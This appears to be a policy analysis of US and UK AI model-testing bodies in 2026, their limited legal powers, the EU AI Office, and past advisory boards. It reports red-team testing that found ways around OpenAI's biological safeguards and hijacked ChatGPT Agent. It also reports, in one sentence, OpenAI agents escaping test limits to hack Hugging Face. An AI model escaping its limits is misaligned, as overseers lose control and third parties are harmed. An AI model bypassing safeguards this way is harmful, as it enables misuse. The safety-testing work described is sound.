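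The first change of name reflected a change of policy, much as the UK government's did when it dropped "ethics" from the name of its own centre. Axios recalls that the centre was expected to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI, yet it continued to evaluate models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The second change probably means less, because Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

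#### What the centre's tests can require

The centre relies on voluntary agreements to test models before their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. In May 2026 the centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A company gives the centre access to a model, staff look for abilities that could threaten national security, and the company decides what to do about the results.

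NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to its official description. It leads only the unclassified tests. It also helps industry write standards, which are voluntary too. The description does not authorise it to demand a model, order a company to fix one or delay a release.

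The Associated Press compared the AI centre's role with federal car safety work, in which researchers crash-test cars, publish the results and set national standards that manufacturers must meet. The centre can test an AI model if the developer provides access, but it cannot set binding standards.

The testing centre has more freedom in two situations. Its staff can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, without asking permission. The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI for a platform that federal employees use. A company could lose a customer because of a bad result there, although the purchasing agency would make that decision.

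Under its official description, the centre must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This is an awkward fit with testing, because the office that looks for dangers in a company's models is also supposed to help protect that company from foreign regulators.

The Commerce Department announced the newest agreements on 5 May, but within a week the details had disappeared from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page first showed an error message and later redirected to the centre's own site. The department gave no explanation. This does not mean that the companies withdrew, but without the department's account, it became hard for outsiders to check whether the agreements existed and what the companies had agreed to do.

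### The centre's year in 2026

The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and removed him after four days. A Commerce official told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was on bad terms.

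Burns's career was already known, so a worry about conflicts of interest would have been a reason not to choose him in the first place. One can reasonably object to hiring a director from a company whose models the centre tests, but that objection would also have applied to his time at OpenAI.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. Arvind Raman took over as acting director while remaining director of NIST. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

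It also has little money. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. IFP, a Washington think tank, put the centre's operating budget at $15 million, so the two may have counted different things. IFP estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year, roughly the British level, to do everything the administration's AI plan asks of it. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't regard the testers as a serious obstacle, though it may also find their work useful.

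#### How far publication stopped

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

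Three weeks later Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre publish again. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that the centre's research helped American companies that build models and the tests for them. He addressed it to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, rather than to the commerce secretary, whose department includes the centre.

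The centre published two assessments of Chinese models in July, so the Associated Press was too sweeping when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The centre found the model potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with British testers of another Chinese model, followed on 23 July. One of its tests measured whether a model given a software flaw can build a complete working attack.

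NIST's publication list also includes work on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" here means the extra help an AI system gives someone with a task, such as making a weapon.

The list includes no new assessment of an unreleased American model after the June instruction. The centre has kept publishing about Chinese models and testing methods, but the public does not see what it finds in the American models it tests before release. Those findings are the most likely to embarrass an American company, and they would show whether a company had ignored a warning.

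### Moving closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre, which would explain why Budd wrote to them in June. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

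The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials told it that the White House had recently asked people at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

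The critics' case is easier to support so far. The centre was never independent of the president, since Lutnick is also a presidential appointee, but its reports on American models stopped after White House officials reportedly became involved in running it. The arrangement is also informal and has no published terms of reference, so outsiders cannot tell whether Kratsios may edit a finding or whether a scientist who objects can raise it with anyone else.

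The other reading is still plausible, because by the summer of 2026 White House officials were making decisions that the centre's staff could usefully advise on. A technical warning might reach Kratsios in an hour instead of passing through two layers of the Commerce Department. But this access would make the centre more influential only if officials were willing to act on unwelcome results, and there is no public example of them doing so. The extra money had not arrived by November either.

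### The framework that nobody outside can read

The order behind the June pause, which Trump signed on 2 June, told officials to devise a way of testing how well advanced AI models can hack. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it is supposed to work:

1. National security agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
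3. The government asks a participating developer for access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before wider release.

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the White House had not immediately explained what the tests would measure or how the results would be reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stressed that the government was inviting companies to take part and could not compel them. The tests cover only hacking, so they would not detect whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

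On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to see it and received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages showed little beyond the names of two officials involved, Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that secrecy was the "one clearly wrong way" to handle AI risk, because it invites corruption and hides mistakes. The government does not appear to have published the framework since.

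Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and detailed hacking tests might help criminals. But these risks don't justify hiding who makes the decisions, how long they have, or how a company can challenge a mistake. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's analysis, objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check for errors. She suggested that federally funded research centres with security clearance check the results, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra check would take time, but she thought this manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

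The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) questioned whether the administration could run such a system well, arguing that it had gutted the agencies it needed and was open to pressure from outside interests.

### Who decided which customers got new models

The White House was reportedly influencing deployment decisions before the framework was ready. Anthropic had been choosing which organisations could use Mythos, its model for cybersecurity work, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a CNBC report that both companies now needed the government's approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

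Both descriptions could be accurate. A company may be legally free to refuse and still think it unwise to offend an administration that buys its products and decides where its suppliers can sell chips. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful if the Post was right about why Burns lost his job.

| Who | Role in 2026 | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing centre | Tests models that companies lend it, and open-weight models that anyone can download | None beyond persuasion |
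| NSA director | Decides which models count as covered frontier models | Can trigger a request for early access, which the developer may refuse |
| White House | Reportedly approves partners for restricted cybersecurity models | No published legal authority, but apparently enough influence to keep an organisation off the list |
| AI companies | Build the models and choose when to release them | The final legal decision, subject to ordinary law |

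If CNBC's sources were right, the White House had more practical power over these models than the federal office that tested them. That power was narrower than the headlines suggested. The reported approvals concerned early access to models with unusual hacking abilities, and do not show that the White House was approving every new chatbot. But an organisation that the White House kept off an early-access list would have had no published criteria to cite in its favour.

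### Releases that the centre's findings changed

The best evidence that the centre has changed a product comes from 2025, when OpenAI said the centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a tool that operates websites and software for its user. An attacker could have exploited them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites. The centre's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

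This case does well on all four questions. The finding was specific, OpenAI could not have planned to fix flaws it did not know about, the product changed, and nobody else is known to have reported the same problem. It counts as changed conditions. But the agent was already on the market, and the repair took OpenAI very little work. Companies usually welcome reports of flaws they can fix in a day. A harder test of the centre's influence would be a danger its staff found that nobody could fix before a planned launch.

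There is no publicly known case of a developer changing a model's release because of the centre's tests. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their results, and both companies released the models. The assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared a month after Z.ai had released the model, too late to affect the release.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the American system for vetting models has "little influence over real outcomes". The public evidence supports this, although a company may have delayed a model after a private warning without telling anyone. Since June 2026 such a delay would have been even harder to detect, because the centre no longer publishes its reports on American models, which might have mentioned it.

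## The UK AI Security Institute and proposals for legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times the budget of its US counterpart but no more legal power. It tests advanced models before their release, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model, fix one or delay a launch. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to withhold new models from the institute, and British ministers had no law to invoke. Two parliamentary committees called for tougher rules that autumn.

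### What the institute does that an ethics board does not

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on the Frontier AI Taskforce. In February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. A month earlier, ministers had split up what remained of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had studied bias. The institute therefore did not take over the centre's job, and it does not rule on whether a company should sell a product.

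An ethics board learns about a product mostly from the people who want to launch it. AISI, by contrast, employs researchers and engineers who can run a model themselves, attack its safeguards and find faults its developer missed. They also write testing software, including a free tool called Inspect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect. Ten other countries have set up bodies similar to AISI.

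In 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and by December it had tested more than 30 models. Its tests of models before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite the technology department's accounts for 2025–26. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement did not give the institute's share.

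### How one test led to repairs at OpenAI

In September 2025 OpenAI described a long test of the safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. The test had begun in May, while OpenAI was preparing to release ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

1. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, and access to the reasoning of the software that watches for misuse.
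2. AISI's staff looked for ways around the safeguards, especially methods that worked on many different harmful requests.
3. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports.
4. OpenAI repaired its software, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters.
5. The testers tried again to see whether the repairs held.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, AISI changed the product, as the American centre did when it found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But other outsiders were attacking the same safeguards, so some of the faults might have been found anyway. OpenAI released both products that summer, so this is a case of changing the conditions of a release. AISI is not publicly known to have persuaded any company to delay or cancel one.

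The institute's testers could see why ChatGPT had refused a request, which made its weak points easier to find. Someone trying to misuse it at home sees only the refusal. No British law entitled the testers to this access, and OpenAI could have given them much less.

### The 17-day dispute over American models

In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the Commons science committee were worried by news that AISI could not access some developers' models. In July 2026, the committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee cited US restrictions on access to the latest models from Anthropic and then from OpenAI.

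The September dispute began when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations and not to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them.

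Mythos 5.1 is the only model Anthropic is known to have withheld. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also linked the request to the three models launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed this.

A senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared their models with partners. The official said the US should go first because "they're American companies" and described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but when it announced Mythos 5.1 it had written that it was working with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible". OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed the story and that AISI's director, Henry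 de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

The American reason makes some sense for a model like Mythos, a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills. Officials may want to fix any security holes it can find in government computers before anyone abroad has a copy. The reason is weaker for holding back a model that is about to go on general sale. Once Opus 5.5 was on the market, the institute could use it like any other customer. The testers stood to lose time before the launch, when Anthropic could still have changed the model without taking it away from paying users.

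On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described this as a softer stance on international safety work, but neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. The usual figure of 17 days for the institute's wait matches the gap between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the institute waited longer than 17 days for at least one model.

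Nobody suggested that AISI's staff had leaked a secret or treated a company unfairly. The companies may have been willing to continue cooperating, but their goodwill was not enough because another government had more influence over them than Britain did.

### What the Commons committee found

Two days after the Telegraph's report, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on AI safety. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the MPs first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned AISI and senior officials.

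The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. The committee's members, from three parties, praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but noted that it is not a regulator. They identified ten gaps in the UK's rules, three of which directly concern the institute.

The first is access. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release" and listed the lack of a statutory power to obtain them as a gap. The September dispute was a recent example.

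Testing a model can show how it responds to attacks, but independent verification of some company claims requires access to records. For example, a tester would need a company's records to check its claim that staff investigate every serious warning from its monitoring software. At a hearing on 30 November, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the exchange. Companies can have good reasons to redact, since a full description of a safeguard may help people defeat it, but they could still let a government tester with security clearance read the whole document.

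The third gap is that AISI lacks the power to restrict or halt a deployment, so a developer can release a model that AISI considers too dangerous. The committee thought decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

Such a power would be hard to use without an agreed limit. The first gap the committee lists is the lack of a definition of acceptable harm, and experts would find it hard to supply one. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Without a published limit, a minister would have to decide each case while the company, its customers and the newspapers argued over it.

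#### Risks that a test before release would miss

Some of the other gaps concern dangers that even compulsory testing before release would not catch. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. An inspection at product launch would have come too late to prevent the hack. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). The committee therefore listed controls on training and internal use, and compulsory reporting of incidents, among the gaps.

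Open-weight models are a further difficulty, because a developer cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. The AI Security Institute has found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. So if a British regulator blocked a closed model because of its hacking ability, a similar model might be free to download within the year. The delay would not remove the danger, but it could still give hospitals and banks time to repair their systems.

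The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese companies outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. It therefore recommended combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also argued that safety rules would help the economy, because people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. That argument is plausible for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but less obvious for chatbots, which more than a billion people already use without such rules.

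### The institute's letter to the prime minister

Eleven days after the committee reported, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks of AI. De Zoete and the institute's research director, Nate Burnikell, warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

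They were especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, AI agents already write code, repair research equipment and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute thought progress could slow down as well as speed up.

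De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. They warned in their conclusion, which Self (2026) quoted in *Burnham*, that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

The early signs of such an acceleration would appear inside a company, in its research records and unreleased models, so a body that sees only finished products would notice them late. The passages Burnham read to MPs contained warnings rather than a request for powers, but the warnings strengthen the case for letting the institute see what companies do before a model is ready.

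Some press reports made the letter sound more definite than it was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed the statement that self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" to the institute. In Byrne's transcript, these are Burnham's own words, added after a quotation in which the institute called the matter highly uncertain.

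Burnham published the letter the day after he received it and quoted it to MPs as a reason to start "a new conversation about AI". The institute can claim some influence over that speech, but he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. He also said people in the AI companies had told him governments needed to intervene.

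### Four designs for the institute

The four main ways to arrange testing and legal power differ in who can demand access to a model and who makes the final decision on its release.

| Design | Who can insist on access | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary technical body | Nobody | The developer |
| Statutory right of access | The institute | The developer |
| Institute as regulator | The institute | The institute |
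| Separate regulator | The institute or the regulator, depending on the law | The regulator |

One option is to **keep the institute voluntary**, as it is now. This arrangement has produced results without legislation. Engineers can agree on a new kind of test in a week, whereas a law might describe methods that are out of date before it takes effect. Companies may also offer more than a law would demand, as OpenAI did in 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access by giving it other work, such as helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and developing ways to verify companies' claims and trace what AI agents do. They warn against overstretching its technical staff. The additional work would keep the institute useful if a company withheld a model, but it would not reveal problems with that model.

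Parliament could give AISI a **right of access** by requiring developers to lend it their most capable models for a fixed period before releasing them in Britain. AISI's findings would remain advisory. This small change is aimed at what went wrong in September. A company that wanted to cooperate would also have a better answer to a foreign government, because it could cite a legal duty.

The duty would not always work. A right tied to a British release would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. If British law conflicted with a White House request, a company might delay its British launch. The law would bind Google DeepMind most firmly, because its headquarters are in London, although it was not one of the two companies named in September. Parliament would also have to define access carefully. A company could satisfy a vague law by providing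 the ordinary product a few days early while withholding the prototypes and monitoring records that made the 2025 test so productive.

Turning the institute into a regulator would let the people who discover a serious danger act on it at once, without having to persuade another agency. Britain would also need only one team of specialists. The Commons committee stressed that the government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills. Two public bodies would compete for the same few people, whom companies can pay far more.

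However, the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which works closely with the prime minister. If it blocked an American model, the US government would reasonably treat that as the prime minister's decision. To be a credible regulator, the institute would need legal independence, lawyers, an appeals process and published standards. Its researchers would spend part of their time defending old decisions instead of testing new models.

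**One option is a separate regulator that uses the institute's tests.** The Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). A separate regulator could weigh AISI's results against other evidence and give the company a hearing. It could also deal with discrimination, privacy violations and other harms the institute does not cover.

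The regulator would take years to build and would need enough in-house experts to understand a technical report. If testing remained voluntary, it would also have the institute's main weakness, because it could not act on tests that nobody had been able to run. This design therefore makes most sense together with a right of access.

### Would regulatory power cost the institute its candour?

Companies now tell AISI about weaknesses in their products because they expect help fixing them. If the same information could lead to a fine or a ban, their lawyers would want to approve every conversation, and engineers would answer only the questions they were asked. AISI could then have a legal right to examine models but know less about how they fail than it does now.

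This is a serious objection, particularly for safety research, where the most useful information is often something the tester did not know to ask for. A law that requires a company to hand over a model cannot easily make its engineers volunteer their concerns.

Banks and drug companies give regulators sensitive information every day, because they cannot do business otherwise and because the law protects what they disclose. Voluntary testing can itself discourage candour. A tester that depends on an invitation has a reason to soften its public reports, since a company that dislikes one can withhold its next model. There is no evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

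Air safety offers a way to keep much of the trust. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel evidence, but its job is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. It cannot fine an airline or ground its aircraft. Anyone who receives one of its recommendations must reply within 90 days and explain what they are doing about it. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, writes and enforces the rules. A similar arrangement would let AISI compel access and require developers to respond to its recommendations, while another body decided on penalties.

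The comparison is imperfect, because air accident investigators usually work after a crash, whereas AISI tests a product that a company is impatient to sell. If AISI found a grave danger, it would have to tell the regulator, and every company would know that. But the objection applies much more strongly to making AISI the regulator than to giving it a right of access, because a company has less reason to hide an ordinary fault from a tester that cannot punish it.

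### The EU AI Office's powers

The European Union already has legal powers over AI developers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the AI Act, developers of these models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

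The Commission can enforce these duties in four ways:

- it can demand documents and information;
- it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to provide access, including to source code;
- it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

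A developer that ignores a request made under the third power can be fined. Neither AISI nor its American counterpart has any of these powers.

Under the Act, a developer still does not need the AI Office's approval before it puts a model on sale. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice normally give the office a safety report by the time of release, which leaves little time to test the model. The office also needs grounds to evaluate a model, such as inadequate information from the developer or a warning from its scientific panel. AISI's voluntary tests can start earlier and be more thorough if the company agrees.

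The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Four months later, it does not appear to have announced a fine, a recall or a compulsory evaluation of a general-purpose model. It may have sent private requests for information, which would be a normal first step. It is too early to tell whether the powers are useless or have led companies to change their models.

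The AI Act would not have settled the September dispute either, because it applies to models on the EU market and Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. The EU would have more leverage later, since a company that wants European customers must eventually accept its rules. Britain could also make access to its market depend on compliance, but that market is smaller, with about 70 million people compared with the EU's 450 million.

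### The government's position

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and move the institute further from ministers' control. No such law followed, just as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation never received the independence it had been promised.

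By June 2026 the government was emphasising growth. In a Lords debate, it said that regulation must enable innovation as well as protect people, and cited a bill to let businesses test new products under special rules (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Burnham became prime minister in July. In October, his government was still struggling to agree on how far new AI rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

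On 30 November Burnham set out four principles: people must be able to control AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check the developers' work, and AI must serve the public good. He told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

These principles overlap with the Commons committee's findings on verification and incidents, but they do not give anyone new powers. The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham had asked companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Companies can decline that help. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains binding rules, including a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the office describes it as covering essential services,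 data centres and IT suppliers, not the release of AI models.

Burnham is concentrating on an international agreement. In Byrne's transcript he called the four principles "the start of a conversation about global guardrails", and the announcement from the Prime Minister's Office did not mention a separate AI bill. There is a good argument for working with other countries, because British law cannot reach a model that an American company keeps in the United States, whereas an agreement that included the US government might. But the G20 could take much longer to reach an agreement than Parliament would to pass an act, because some of its members disagree on most other issues. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027.

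The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. By convention the government answers a select committee's report within two months, so its reply on access, verification and the power to stop a release should come by about mid-January 2027.

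## When advice changed a deployment decision: the cases compared

The UK's AI Security Institute cannot stop a release, but OpenAI repaired its safeguards after the institute's tests. Several older bodies also changed a product without the power to require it. In the table, "strength" means how well public evidence shows that the advice, rather than something else, changed the decision.

| Body | Years | Basis | Access before launch | Right to publish | Duty to respond | Clearest effect on a deployment decision | Strength | Fate |
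|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | From 2014 | Terms of the sale to Google | Unknown | None known | None known | None known | None | Faded from view after one reported meeting |
| EU expert group | 2018–2020 | Commission decision | None; it advised on law | Yes | None known | None; shaped the AI Act | None for products | Mandate ended |
| DeepMind Health's panel | 2016–2018 | Company's own terms | Partial | Yes | None, but the company replied | Clearer alert button | Moderate | Closed when Google took over the business |
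| Google's ATEAC | Nine days in 2019 | Company announcement | None; it never met | Google planned a summary report | None | None | None | Google cancelled it |
| Axon's board | 2018–2022 | Company's written principles | Yes, until Axon broke its promise | Yes, once a product was public | None known | Withdrawal of a social-media tool | Moderate; members' account | Disbanded after nine of twelve members resigned |
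| Microsoft's Aether | 2016 to now | Company decision | Yes | None known | None known | Refusal to sell face recognition for traffic stops | Moderate; company's account | Survives with a narrower role |
| OpenAI's well-being council | 2025 to now | Company announcement | Yes, for adult mode | None stated | None | Delay of adult mode | Weak | No announced end; two members gone |
| West Midlands committee | 2019 to now | Terms agreed with the police | Yes, for the Lab's projects | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, ordinarily with reasons | Cancellation of the violence tool | Fairly strong | Survives with a new name and wider remit |
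| UK data ethics centre | 2018–2025 | Ministers' decision | Rarely | Yes | None in law | None; shaped transparency policy | None for products | Ministers closed its board, then split up its work |
| Homeland Security board | 2024–2025 | Executive order | None | Through the department | None known | None known | None | Ended on the new president's first day |
| National AI Advisory Committee | 2022 to now | Statute | None | Yes | Report to Congress, with no penalty for silence | None; may have shaped staffing rules | None for products | Exists, with little public activity |
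| US testing centre | 2023 to now | Department's decision and voluntary agreements | If the company agrees | Restricted in practice since June 2026 | None | Repair of flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Strong | Active, under its third name |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 to now | Government decision and voluntary agreements | If the company agrees | Yes, in practice | None | Repair of OpenAI's biological safeguards | Fairly strong; company's account | Active |

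The UK's Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met in March 2026, is too new to compare.

Seven of the thirteen bodies can plausibly claim to have changed a product. Only three of those claims involve a cancellation: Axon's social-media tool, Microsoft's traffic-stop sale and the West Midlands violence tool. Most of the other changes required little of the company.

### Why the evidence is lopsided

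These bodies are the ones that left records, so they are not a random sample. A public collapse like that of Google's council leaves a clearer record than quiet persuasion does.

DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, an internal group, is a possible success. Schuett and colleagues credit it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but their source is a post by DeepMind's own staff. Outsiders have no independent account of what the committee changed.

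The evidence for nearly every success in the table comes from an interested party. Microsoft described the sale it refused, OpenAI described the repairs it made, and former members of Axon's ethics board described the tool Axon withdrew. The West Midlands committee is the main exception, because its minutes recorded the arguments as they happened.

Publication also distorts the comparison. When a body publishes its advice, outsiders can check whether anyone followed it, so bodies that publish will appear more influential than those that keep their advice secret, even if they are not.

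Finally, the possible causes tend to occur together. The West Midlands committee saw tools early, reviewed them one at a time, published its advice and had a guaranteed place in the process. Nobody can tell from one committee which of these mattered. With only thirteen bodies to compare, one newly leaked memo could change the pattern.

### Five explanations

Timing probably matters more when the advice is to stop a product than when it is to repair one, because a company can patch a product at any time but finds it harder to abandon one that customers already use. The West Midlands case best fits the expectation that advice works better before managers have committed themselves, since the committee rejected the violence tool while the team was still redesigning it and before any officer relied on it. The US testing centre's case fits it least, since the centre reported the flaws in ChatGPT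 Agent after the launch and OpenAI still fixed them. Early advice can also fail, as it did when DeepMind Health's panel warned about Alphabet.

A second possibility is that advisers need a specific product to review. All seven bodies with a plausible effect had one. The four that advised on general policy changed no known product, although this is partly a matter of definition, since general advice is hard to link to a single launch. Axon supplied both the case that fits this explanation best and the one that fits it worst. It withdrew the social-media tool after its board objected, but announced the school drone even though the board had voted against a milder version. Axon could claim that the drone was a different product from the one the board rejected, so advice specific enough to be useful may also be easy to get around.

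Publicity helped most with Axon's drone, which the company paused only when most of the board was resigning. It explains Microsoft's decision least well, because by its own account the company turned down the traffic-stop sale after a private review and told the public later. Axon also withdrew its social-media tool without any reported public campaign. Most of these bodies seem to have treated publicity as a fallback for when persuasion failed.

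OpenAI's adult mode is the best evidence that allies matter, since the company shelved it only after employees and investors had objected as well as the council. But investors may have been able to stop the feature by themselves, so the council deserves less credit if this explanation is right. The West Midlands case fits the explanation worst, because a police force has no investors and its managers had backed the violence project. Employees are not always allies of an advisory body either, and at Google they forced one to close.

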